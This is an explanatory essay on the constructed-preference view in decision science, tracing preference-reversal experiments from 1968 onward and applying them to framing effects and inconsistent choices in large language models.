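# Constructed preferences and the choices of language models

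## What preferences and utility functions are, and how a language model makes a choice

In decision science, the study of how people judge and choose, the constructed-preference view is that people often form a preference when asked for it, from cues in the question, rather than relying on a ranking they already have. Psychologists have argued for this view since the 1970s, based on experiments with people. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models give answers that look like preferences and can change depending on how the question is asked.

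*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) describes an experiment from November 2026 in which models chose between two responses to an outbreak threatening 600 people. The safe program saves 200 people for certain. The risky one has a 1-in-3 chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. A second version describes the same outcomes as deaths: under the safe program 400 people "will die for certain", while under the risky one there is a 1-in-3 chance that nobody dies, and otherwise all 600 die. Chandramouli and Gernand also wrote matching pairs about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, and ran every version 30 times. Across all four topics, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, chose the safe option in 100% of the runs framed as gains and 38% of the runs framed as losses.

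All six models in the experiment moved in that direction, by 27 to 79 percentage points. But *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on risky choices and found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems such as mathematics, were insensitive to whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses, while conversational models were highly sensitive to it. Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models answering directly. They also concede that their two outbreak texts may not read as exact complements, since the first doesn't mention the 400 deaths.

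Even so, a gap of 62 points makes it unclear whether GPT-4.1 prefers the sure rescue to the gamble. If it does, most of its answers to the loss wording contradict that preference. Otherwise, there may have been no preference for its answers to reflect.

### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

In economics, a preference is a comparison between options. Someone who ranks coffee above tea prefers coffee, and someone who ranks them equally is indifferent. A person's comparisons form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if the person considers A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, they also consider A at least as good as C.

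Being indifferent between two options is different from having no ranking of them. A person who is indifferent between two jobs has compared them and found them equally good, so a slightly higher salary on one should settle the choice. A person who has no ranking of the jobs may still be unable to choose after the raise. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models mark this difference by offering the answers "Equal" and "Depends" alongside the two actions in a moral dilemma. Most experiments accept only A or B, so a model with no ranking of the pair still returns a letter, which the experimenter records as a preference.

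A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. If someone prefers coffee to tea, tea to water, and coffee to water, we can number each drink by counting how many of the three it is at least as good as, including itself. Coffee gets 3, tea 2 and water 1. The same method works for any finite list of outcomes if the person's preferences among them are complete and transitive, and tied outcomes get equal numbers.

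If the person instead prefers water to coffee, and the other two preferences stay the same, the ranking becomes a cycle that no numbers can represent. Coffee's number would have to be larger than tea's, tea's larger than water's, and water's larger than coffee's, which would make coffee's number larger than itself. The person can also lose money. Starting with water, they pay a cent to swap it for tea, another to swap the tea for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for water, so they have water again but are three cents poorer. Economists call this a money pump. Buchanan and Foster point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) that a counterparty could run the same scheme against a model that trades on someone's behalf.

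The numbers 3, 2 and 1 show only the order of the options. The numbers 100, 2 and 1 would represent the same ranking, so this utility is *ordinal*. Preferences over gambles can also show how far apart the options are. Expected utility theory values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. If the person with the orderly ranking is indifferent between tea for certain and a coin toss between coffee and water, the utility of tea must therefore be exactly halfway between the other two, for example 10 for coffee, 5 for tea and 0 for water. The relative sizes of the gaps are now meaningful, so the utility is on an *interval* scale, like temperature in Celsius. If $u$ is such a function, $au + b$ works equally well for any positive $a$ and any $b$.

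Because $b$ can take any value, the scale has no natural zero, and researchers have to choose one. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, put it at buying nothing; Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put it at the outcome "no change". The choice affects ratios of utilities. With water at 0, coffee is worth twice as much as tea. Adding 10 to every number lowers the ratio to four to three without changing any preference. Some researchers estimate utilities from a model's choices and use them to compute "exchange rates" between outcomes, which therefore also depend on the zero.

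A utility function defined on outcomes must give the same ranking of the two programs in the outbreak problem under both wordings, because the possible outcomes are the same: 0, 200 or 600 survivors. If each additional life adds the same utility, the programs tie, because a third of 600 is 200. If later lives add less than earlier ones, the safe program ranks higher, and if they add more, the gamble does. Random error can't explain a difference between the wordings either, unless the wording also changes the error. GPT-4.1's answers over the four topics therefore fit no utility function defined on outcomes alone. A function could fit them if it treated "200 saved" and "400 dead" as separate outcomes with separate utilities, but it would be little more than a list of the answers.

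### Two kinds of invariance

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic writes that preferences can be represented as the maximisation of utility only if two requirements hold. *Description invariance* means that equivalent descriptions of the options yield the same preference order. *Procedure invariance* means that equivalent methods of elicitation yield the same order. Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person or a model to express a preference, such as choosing, pricing or rating.

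A shopper who buys yoghurt labelled "95% fat-free" but not the same yoghurt labelled "5% fat" violates description invariance. GPT-4.1 did much the same in the outbreak problem and its companion problems. Wording can also determine whether a model expresses a preference at all. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that, across seven models, switching between gain and loss wording changed the recommendation in 32% of 6,644 matched sets of answers. The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and a minority of changes were outright reversals.

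A buyer violates procedure invariance if she picks the blue one of two second-hand bicycles when asked which she wants, but names a higher price for the red one when asked separately for the most she would pay for each. In the laboratory version, described in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), people choose between two lotteries in one task and state a cash value for each lottery on its own in another. When the two tasks rank the same pair in opposite orders, the result is called a preference reversal. This finding first led psychologists to doubt that people consult a ranking. Language models also produce reversals. Ford and colleagues asked models for the most a described user would pay for each item, and separately for the price change that would make the user indifferent between two offers. With Claude Opus 4.8, the two methods clearly favoured opposite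 offers in 6 of 48 comparisons.

Both requirements contain the word "equivalent", and much of the disagreement is about what counts as equivalent. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents 218 pairs of moral questions, including one about a badly injured deer. In one version, a friend is waiting for an instruction, and the question is whether to tell him to euthanise the deer. In the other, the friend will euthanise it unless someone intervenes, and the question is whether to stop him. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer suffering in the first version and dead in the second. GPT-4o-mini answered "no" to both questions in 45% of the pairs, which Lee and colleagues count as a bias toward inaction.

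But the two versions differ in their default outcome as well as their wording. Someone who thinks intervening is worse than standing by can answer "no" to both without contradicting themselves. A failure of invariance is evidence against a fixed ranking of outcomes only to the extent that the two questions present the same choice. The outbreak pair comes much closer to presenting the same choice than the deer pair does.

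### Three umpires

Slovic opens his article with a story that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler told in 1990. Three baseball umpires explain how they call pitches. The first calls them as he sees them, and the second calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

Tversky and Thaler match each umpire to a view of values. On the first view, values exist, like body temperature, and people perceive and report them as well as they can, possibly with bias. On the second, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. On the third, people commonly construct values during elicitation. Tversky and Thaler judged that the third view best fit the research they reviewed. The word "commonly" leaves room for preferences that people already hold.

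The second umpire's view is the easiest to test, because anyone who knows their values directly should give matching answers to equivalent questions, apart from occasional mistakes. The first and third views are harder to tell apart. On the first view, GPT-4.1 might hold some ranking of the safe and risky programs that the loss wording distorts, and a researcher would try to measure the distortion and correct for it. On the third view, there is no underlying ranking to recover. One gap between two wordings cannot settle which view is right, since both can explain it. Evidence from many methods can do more. If a ranking exists before anyone asks, it should remain detectable despite the different biases of the methods, whereas a ranking that the method creates should change with the method.

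### How a language model answers

The umpires' question takes an odd form for a language model, because engineers know the mechanics of its choices in detail. A model takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit. A fixed formula, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities:

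$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(u_i(x)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j(x)/\tau)}$$

Here $x$ is the whole text so far, $u_i(x)$ is the score of token $i$ after that text, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose the prompt ends with a request for "A" or "B", the scores are 2 for "A" and 1 for "B", and all other tokens have negligible probability. At temperature 1 the model answers "A" about 73% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the share rises to 88%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Chandramouli and Gernand ran their models at temperature 1, so repeated runs of one prompt could differ.

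Buchanan and Foster observe that economists have long used this formula to model human choice, with a person picking the option that has the highest sum of utility and random noise. They therefore treat the scores as utilities that a researcher can read directly from the model. Within one prompt, every option has a score, so the options always form a transitive order. Transitivity is a real test only when the comparisons come from separate prompts. The models in their study, which chose between investment portfolios, passed that test perfectly or nearly so. But moving a portfolio to a different place in the menu could change its score, and adding a clearly worse third portfolio could change the gap between the other two, so a score belongs to an option as it appears in a particular prompt.

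A model can also write out reasoning before it answers. It adds one token to the text, computes new probabilities from the longer text, and repeats. Trhlik and colleagues let models write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before they had to choose A or B. The model's answer then depends on that reasoning, so a token picked by chance early on can affect the choice.

The weights, the billions of numbers that determine these computations, stay fixed while people use the model. Nothing passes from one separate call to the next unless someone puts it in the prompt. Marks and Vollberg (2026) used this in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, where they asked models to rate how winning or losing money would feel. In one condition, each rating had its own prompt. In another, called "memory", they pasted the model's earlier ratings into each new prompt, and the pattern of ratings changed.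 People in a long experiment may remember their earlier answers and try to stay consistent with them, but GPT-4.1 could not do this because each run of the outbreak problem was a new conversation.

Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text by many authors. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and behave as they want, often by rewarding responses that human raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters facing ambiguous or value-laden tasks may construct their preferences on the spot. If so, some of the ratings a model learns from do not reflect stable preferences.

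A system prompt is a block of instructions that a developer or experimenter places before the user's message. GPT-4.1's system prompt began by describing it as a participant in a decision-making study. A persona is the character a model takes on through training or through its prompt. Lee and colleagues used system prompts to create five moral philosopher personas, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, while building their test questions.

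A model's preferences can be both stored in its weights and computed for each prompt. A pocket calculator has no list containing the product of 317 and 48, but its circuits determine the answer before anyone presses a key, and it computes that answer afresh each time. A model's weights likewise determine its probabilities for every possible prompt, including the different probabilities it gives to "200 saved" and "400 dead". The dispute is about what the weights store. They might encode an evaluation of outcomes that the model uses to answer many different questions, which would count as a stored ranking here even if the model contains no list of outcomes. Or they might encode a large collection of responses to cues, which produce different rankings for different prompts.

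Buchanan and Foster show that the first arrangement is possible, at least on a small scale. They fine-tuned an open model (trained its weights further) toward a chosen level of risk aversion, and its portfolio choices then closely matched the target. This took deliberate training on a single trade-off between risk and return. It is an empirical question whether ordinary training produces anything as orderly across outcomes as different as money, human lives and the model's own shutdown.

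## 1968 to 1990: preference reversals and the doubt about a stored ranking

The experiments that made psychologists doubt that people consult a stored ranking began with simple gambles. *Relative Importance of Probabilities and Payoffs in Risk Taking* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1968) used bets such as a 30% chance of winning 16 dollars with a 70% chance of losing 4. People relied mainly on the probabilities when they chose between two bets or rated how attractive a bet was, but mainly on the sums of money when they named a price for a bet. Their prices depended on the possible win if they liked the bet, and on the possible loss if they disliked it.

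Slovic and Lichtenstein explained the prices by anchoring and adjustment. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts with the prize, which is already a sum of money, and lowers that figure to allow for the odds and the possible loss. Turning a probability into dollars is hard, so some people just subtract a fixed amount, and others multiply the prize by the chance of winning and forget about the loss. The price therefore tends to stay too close to the prize, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting figure.

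This explanation led to a prediction about two bets, one that will probably win a modest sum and one that is a long shot at a large sum. If people choose by probabilities and price by payoffs, many should choose the likely win but name a higher price for the long shot. Expected utility theory rules out that combination because the same utilities determine both answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found this pattern in three experiments with students, and then took the bets to the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas.

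### The casino bets

The casino study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973), paired a likely win, called a P bet, with a long shot, called a $ bet or dollar bet. Each chip was worth 25 cents. One typical pair looked like this:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips |
| Dollar bet | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips |

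The two bets have the same expected value, which is the average result over many plays:

$$\text{P bet: } \frac{11 \times 12 - 1 \times 24}{12} = \frac{108}{12} = 9 \text{ chips}$$

$$\text{Dollar bet: } \frac{2 \times 79 - 10 \times 5}{12} = \frac{108}{12} = 9 \text{ chips}$$

A person who maximises expected utility may prefer either bet, depending on how much risk they like, but should ask a higher price for the one they prefer. Participants first chose a bet and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Slovic reports that they chose the two bets about equally often, but put the higher price on the dollar bet about 88% of the time. The figure was 87% among those who had chosen the P bet, so knowing which bet someone had chosen was almost no help in predicting which one they would price higher.

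### Could the reversals be mistakes?

Careless answers in either task can produce reversals, but random slips should produce them in both directions. In the first of the 1971 experiments, 173 students considered six pairs of imaginary bets. They chose the P bet but priced the dollar bet higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. Of these students, 127 priced the dollar bet higher every time they had chosen the P bet.

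Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested a more flexible version of this explanation, in which slips may be more common in one task than in the other. Let $p$ be the probability that a student truly prefers the P bet. The model then gives

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

where $a$ is the share of cases in which the P bet won both the choice and the pricing, $d$ is the share in which the dollar bet won both, and $b$ and $c$ are the shares for the two kinds of reversal. The first experiment had $a = 0.085$, $b = 0.425$, $c = 0.031$ and $d = 0.459$, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. But $p(1-p)$ can never exceed 0.25, so no value of $p$ fits. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

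The students did not seem indifferent between the bets, either. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), and the average was 2.94. Ratings were just as high for pairs where they later reversed their preference.

The experiment with the widest range of bets, 49 pairs, gave direct evidence that people choose and price by different methods. People chose the P bet 73% of the time when the dollar bet carried the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when the dollar bet carried the smaller one. The difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The larger the dollar bet's prize relative to the P bet's, the more people priced the dollar bet higher, but relative prizes were unrelated to choices.

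Finally, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel, after long individual instruction. They learned that a spin of the wheel would produce an offer for each bet. The experimenter would buy the bet for that amount if the offer was at least as high as the student's stated price. Otherwise, the student would play the bet. An honest price is the best strategy because asking too much risks missing a good offer and asking too little risks selling at a loss. Six students reversed every time they had chosen the P bet, and another five did so sometimes.

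### How to make money from a reversal

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students who had reversed and tried to talk them out of it. If pointing out the inconsistency didn't work, the experimenter described a money pump that would exploit it. Suppose a student would rather play the P bet but values it at 9 chips and the dollar bet at 15. The experimenter starts with both bets.

1. The student buys the dollar bet for 15 chips, which is what they said it was worth.
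2. The student swaps the dollar bet for the P bet, which they would rather play.
3. The student sells the P bet back for 9 chips, which is what they said it was worth.

The experimenter now has both bets again and 6 of the student's chips, and can start over. Nobody has played a bet.

Six students changed their answers after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about the pump. Two refused and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. One student said that he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the points when pricing, "which gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

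The pump can fail at its first trade, in which a student must buy the dollar bet at the lowest price they said they would sell it for. People often pay less for a bet than they would demand for it, so some people who reverse would refuse this trade. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for buying prices in the experiment with 49 pairs, people bid about 4 cents less than the dollar bets' expected value. In the first experiment, which used selling prices and different bets, participants had asked for $3.56 more than the expected value. Reversals were less common with buying prices, though 46 of 66 participants still made the predicted kind at a higher rate than the opposite kind.

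### Economists try to remove the effect

If these results applied outside the laboratory, they threatened a basic assumption of economics. David Grether and Charles Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They designed their experiments around 13 criticisms and possible flaws that would have made reversals irrelevant to economists. For example, participants might have behaved oddly because the earlier experimenters were psychologists, so economists ran the new sessions.

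Grether and Plott offered special incentives so participants would take the task seriously. They controlled for the order of the tasks and for changes in income, since someone who has just won money may value the next bet differently. They let participants say they were indifferent, so that a forced choice wouldn't be counted as a preference. They also tested whether people were stating high prices as a bargaining tactic. Reversals remained common, which Grether and Plott wrote suggested that "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices".

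Other economists tried stronger measures. Slovic describes one team that raised the face value of the payoffs and gave the two bets in a pair different expected values. Another economist put the cash on a desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses. His participants reversed somewhat less often than Grether and Plott's, but the effect persisted. In the 1990s, economists finally reported market experiments that eliminated it through repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

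### What a reversal implies

Grether and Plott's evidence does not fully support their remark about optimisation, because a reversal can arise in two ways. $P \succ D$ means that a person chooses the P bet over the dollar bet, and $C_P$ and $C_D$ are the prices the person states for them. In a reversal, $P \succ D$ but $C_D > C_P$.

If choosing and pricing are equivalent, as procedure invariance requires, the person is indifferent between each bet and its price: $C_P \sim P$ and $C_D \sim D$. Assume also that the person prefers more money to less, so that $C_D \succ C_P$. Together these give

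$$C_P \sim P \succ D \sim C_D \succ C_P$$

The chain starts and ends with the same sum of money, so that sum would have to be better than itself. A person who reverses must therefore have intransitive preferences or violate procedure invariance, or both. No ranking can account for circular choices, but if the choices are transitive and only the prices conflict with them, there may be a stored ranking that one of the two methods measures incorrectly.

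Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, separated the two failures by adding a cash option. Suppose a person chooses the P bet over the dollar bet, but prices the P bet at 8 chips and the dollar bet at 14. The experimenter also offers a choice between each bet and 11 chips for certain, an amount between the two prices. The two extra choices reveal the source of the reversal:

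| P bet or 11 chips? | Dollar bet or 11 chips? | Source of the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 11 chips | Dollar bet | Intransitive choices |
| 11 chips | 11 chips | Dollar bet priced too high |
| P bet | Dollar bet | P bet priced too low |
| P bet | 11 chips | Both prices wrong |

In the first row, the person chooses the P bet over the dollar bet, the dollar bet over the cash, and the cash over the P bet, which is a cycle. In the second row, the person prices the dollar bet at 14 chips but would rather have 11 chips than the bet.

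The experiment produced reversals at the usual rate, between 40% and 50%. Only about 10% of these came from intransitive choices, and the rest violated procedure invariance. Nearly two-thirds of all reversals came from overpricing the dollar bet alone. "Overpricing" here means that the price is too high to match the person's choices, whether or not those choices are right. The method treats every answer as accurate, so a mistake in one of the extra choices would misclassify a reversal.

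These results undercut several attempts to save utility theory. Some theorists had proposed models that allow intransitive preferences, but intransitivity accounted for only a tenth of the reversals. Others had kept transitivity and given up less central assumptions about how people evaluate gambles, but Tversky and colleagues also found reversals between delayed payments, which involve no gamble. One pair offered 1,600 dollars in a year and a half or 2,500 dollars in five years. Over four such pairs, people chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced it higher only 25% of the time.

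### Why people overprice long shots

Tversky and colleagues favoured an explanation called scale compatibility, in which people give a feature of an option more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) offer two reasons for this in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*. Converting a feature to another scale takes effort and can lead to errors, which may reduce the feature's influence. Asking for an answer in dollars may also draw people's attention to features given in dollars.

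They express the idea in a simple model. A person ranks a bet that offers a probability $p$ of winning $x$ dollars by the quantity

$$\log p + w \log x$$

where $w$ is the weight on money. Take a 35/36 chance of 4 dollars and an 11/36 chance of 16 dollars. The long shot ranks higher if $w$ is greater than

$$\frac{\log(35/11)}{\log(16/4)} \approx 0.83$$

Someone who gives money a weight of 0.7 when choosing and 0.9 when pricing would choose the likely win but ask more for the long shot. Tversky and colleagues estimated both weights for 179 participants and found that 87% gave money more weight when pricing. The model also explains why the mismatch between price and choice occurs mostly with long shots. It implies that the gap between a bet's price and its value in choice is about 20 times as large for a 10% chance of winning as for a 90% chance.

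If reversals occur because prizes and prices are both in money, other kinds of prizes should reduce them. Slovic and colleagues gave 248 students three pairs of bets with cash prizes and three with prizes such as cinema passes or a trip to Hawaii. The rate of reversals was 41% for cash and 24% for the other prizes. Choices hardly differed, as students chose the bet they were more likely to win 63% of the time for cash and 66% for the other prizes. But the share who priced that bet higher rose from 33% to 54%, so the change came from pricing, as the hypothesis implies. Some reversals would be expected to remain because people can still work out roughly what a trip to Hawaii costs.

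People price options one at a time but choose between them side by side, which might also explain reversals. To test this, Slovic and colleagues repeated the experiment with delayed payments, but asked people to rate each payment's attractiveness from 0 to 20 instead of pricing it. Reversals fell from 52% to 11%. People still judged each payment alone, so most of the effect must have come from answering in dollars.

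Scale compatibility also affects judgements that don't involve preference. In another study, 77 students saw 12 companies' 1986 market values in dollars and their 1987 profit ranks. Half predicted the companies' 1987 market values in dollars, and half predicted how the companies would rank by market value that year. In pairs where one company had the higher 1986 value and the other had the better profit rank, students answering in dollars placed the company with the higher 1986 value above the other 72% of the time, compared with 39% for students answering in ranks.

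### Why choices are not neutral either

A further experiment by Slovic and colleagues made it harder to believe what scale compatibility suggests, that prices are biased toward money and that choices are a fairer guide. In the experiment, 200 students evaluated pairs of bets by choosing and by pricing. They also did a matching task, filling in a missing number so that the two bets would be equally attractive. The missing number was a prize for some students and a probability for others.

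The share of answers favouring the likely win was 37% with pricing, 49% when students filled in a prize, 73% when they filled in a probability, and 76% with direct choice. If compatibility were the only influence, the share for direct choice should fall between those for the two fill-in tasks, because a choice is expressed neither in dollars nor in probabilities. Instead, it was at least as high as the share for filling in a probability.

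Slovic and colleagues attributed the difference to the prominence effect, which *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) had described two years earlier. People give the most important feature of an option more weight when choosing than when matching. In one problem from the 1988 paper, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives but at a higher cost per life saved.

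Other groups saw the same problem with one of its four numbers missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. The programme that saved more lives cost 55 million dollars in the original problem. A respondent who wrote 40 million when that number was missing implied that 55 million was too much, and so was counted as preferring the cheaper programme. By this method, only 4% preferred the programme that saved more lives.

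Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggest that people choose by looking for a reason. Saving more lives is a good reason and is easy to defend to others. Matching doesn't let people stop there, because they have to decide how much money the extra lives are worth. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (Fischer and Hawkins, 1993) extended the finding to other tasks. People favoured the option that was better on the most important feature most often when choosing or judging the strength of a preference, less often when giving ratings, and least often when matching or stating a value in money.

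### Could there still be a ranking underneath?

Someone who believes in stored rankings can accept nearly all of this. Most reversals in the 1990 experiment came from people whose choices were transitive. As in the first umpire's view, those people may have had a ranking that their choices reflected and their prices distorted.

It is hard to tell from the road safety problem which answers are biased. People may give too much weight to lives when they choose, or too little when they match. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compare the two methods to weighing objects with a pan balance and a sliding scale. If the two instruments ordered the objects differently, we could find the faulty one by testing both with objects of known weight. But we have no preferences of known strength to check a choice or a price against.

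Inconsistent answers alone can't settle whether people have a stored ranking, because two procedures can disagree even when there is a correct answer. The students' predictions about companies differed depending on whether they answered in dollars or ranks, even though each company had one market value in 1987. But the students probably had no estimate of that value in mind until someone asked. They could likewise have worked out their preferences between unfamiliar bets only when asked, and a preference, unlike a market value, doesn't exist outside the person.

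The experiments are also narrow. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their pairs to produce reversals, with expected values so close that a moderate change in the weight people gave to money could change which option ranked higher. The proof that a reversal violates transitivity or procedure invariance also assumes one stable preference, for more money over less. Slovic accordingly applies the constructed-preference view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, jobs and surgical treatments. He argues that people have no "master list" to read from for such options. They may know before anyone asks that they like money, dislike risk and want fewer deaths on the roads, without having decided how much of one they would give up for another.

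## 1990 to 2008: the theory that preferences are constructed, and its critics

The reversal experiments made it hard to believe that people derive both their choices and their prices from one ranking, but didn't explain how people arrive at either. In a 1992 review and a 1993 book, *The Adaptive Decision Maker*, the decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson proposed that people have a range of strategies for making decisions and pick one to suit the task. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argue in *Constructive consumer choice processes* that people do this because they can process only so much information at once, and that they therefore often have no well-defined preference until they construct one. For example, someone choosing between two flats might compare every feature, but with twenty flats the same person might first rule out any above a certain rent, and so reject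 one they would have chosen after a careful comparison.

Slovic took up this account in 1995 and listed other strategies. People ignore small differences and features that the options share, or think up further advantages for one option until it seems better in every respect. He also applied the theory to surveys in which economists ask people what they would pay for cleaner air or protected wetlands. In one experiment he describes, people chose between better air quality and a better computer, and also gave a cash value for each. 41% chose the cleaner air but put a higher value on the computer. The experimenters had predicted this, because clean air is a nobler reason for a choice and computers have familiar prices. Slovic cites a proposal that the designers of such surveys should act as architects who help people build a defensible value, rather than as archaeologists, because people may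 have no existing value to uncover.

Slovic limited the theory to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, and Payne's group did not apply it to every choice either. Bettman and colleagues wrote that people have firm and stable preferences for some objects. In *The Synthesis of Preference*, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008) accuse later researchers of neglecting this concession.

### A moderate version and a strong version

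The constructed-preference view can mean two quite different things, depending on what people are supposed to have in mind before anyone asks. A standard formula from decision theory helps to separate them. It values an option $x$ by adding up its features:

$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i \, v_i(x)$$

Here $v_i(x)$ is how good option $x$ is on feature $i$, and $w_i$ is how much that feature matters. For a job, one $v$ might be the appeal of an 18-minute commute, and the matching $w$ would be how much the length of the commute matters. Anyone who has all these numbers before seeing any job offers has a stored ranking of jobs.

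On the moderate version, people store facts and many of the $v$s. They know that they dislike long commutes and enjoy having their own office. But they lack a settled set of weights, so they work out the trade-off between commuting and office space when a decision requires it. On the strong version, even the $v$s don't exist until someone asks.

Most researchers in this field hold something like the moderate version. In *Constructing Preferences from Memory* (2006), Elke Weber and Eric Johnson write that people neither build a preference from nothing each time nor keep it fixed forever. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, add that consumers would be foolish to ignore what they learned from earlier purchases. The closest thing to evidence for the strong version is *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005), which reports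 three studies in which people seemed to have no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it. Ariely and his co-authors say only that this happens in some cases.

### Query theory: the order of internal questions

Weber and Johnson treat a preference as something people retrieve from memory piece by piece. Their four-step account became known as query theory.

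1. A person breaks the decision into questions, usually without noticing. A homeowner setting a price might ask herself what is good about the house and what is wrong with it.
2. The task determines the order. Sellers tend to start with the good features, and buyers with the drawbacks.
3. Answering one question makes competing memories harder to reach for a while. In the same way, hearing your old phone number can stop you recalling the new one.
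4. The person judges by what has come to mind, which is mostly answers to whichever question came first.

A seller could therefore ask for more than a buyer would offer even if both had the same facts in memory. This may be why people demand more for a bet they own than they would pay to buy it.

In the 1980s, the psychologist Stephen Hoch tested whether the order in which people list reasons matters. He asked people to list reasons why they would buy a product and reasons why they would not, and varied which list half of them made first. People gave more reasons in whichever list they made first, and those who began with reasons to buy were more likely to predict that they would buy the product. When Hoch left some time between the lists and the prediction, the second list had more influence. Weber and Johnson take this as a sign that memory interference caused the original effect, because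 interference soon wears off. Interference is a better explanation for the first list's loss of advantage than for the second list's gain.

Weber and Johnson also argue that questions can have lasting effects on memory. In one set of studies they describe, people who answered a single question about whether they intended to buy a personal computer bought about a third more computers over the following months than people who had not answered it. This suggests that measuring a preference can change it, though it doesn't test the effect of the order in which people ask themselves questions.

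### Constraint satisfaction: features shift to fit the choice

In the formula above, the features determine the decision. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, propose that the developing decision also changes how the features are valued. They model the mind as a network in which each option and each feature has a level of activation. A short commute raises the activation of the job that has it, and the job in turn raises the activation of the short commute. If one job gains a slight lead, its good features seem better, which increases its lead. It also suppresses the rival job and the features that favour that rival. The process stops when one option is well ahead.

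To test this, they asked 80 students to rate features of jobs from −5 to +5 before the students knew of any offers. The students later chose between two:

| | Splendor | Bonnie's Best |
|---|---|---|
| Commute | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Office | Private office | Cubicle |
| Salary | $39,400 | $40,800 |
| Holiday | Minimal | Generous |

One of the two companies was in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. Most students chose the company in the lively area, 92% when it was Splendor and 72% when it was Bonnie's Best. When they rated the features again, they rated those of the company they had chosen higher than they had at the start, and those of its rival lower. A company's location has little to do with the appeal of a private office, so the choice itself probably changed the ratings.

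The students in the first experiment might just have been justifying a decision they had already made. In a second experiment, Simon and his co-authors removed the difference in location and told another 80 students to hold off deciding, because a third company might buy one of the two employers. The students rated the features again before anyone asked which job they were leaning toward. On a scale from −1 (favouring Bonnie's Best) to 1 (favouring Splendor), those who later chose Bonnie's Best had moved from −0.07 to −0.22 by this second rating, and reached −0.27 after the final choice. Those who later chose Splendor hardly moved, from 0.06 to 0.07 and then 0.11, so the evidence that ratings shift before a decision comes only from the students who chose Bonnie's Best.

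The shift is also short-lived. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, repeated the job experiment with 28 students and found that the ratings had returned to their original level a week later. They then tested 82 students on two pairs of jobs, with a much shorter wait. For the new pair, ratings favoured the chosen job by an average of 0.84 points at the start, 1.56 points at the moment of decision, and 1.01 points about ten minutes later. Ratings were back near their starting level within 15 minutes in three of the four groups of choosers, all except the group that chose Bonnie's Best.

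The starting figure of 0.84 means that, before students saw the offers, they already leaned toward the job they would choose. Simon and colleagues describe the shift as an amplification of existing preferences, and they found no sign that it reverses them. This supports the moderate version. The students already had evaluations of commutes and offices, they exaggerated those evaluations to settle a close decision, and the exaggeration then faded.

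### Evaluability: some features need a comparison

A number can be hard to judge without something to compare it with. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who saw one candidate at a time rated the candidate with 1,000 jobs more highly, because they could tell that a conviction was bad but had no standard for the number of jobs. People who saw both together preferred the candidate with the conviction, because they could compare the numbers of jobs.

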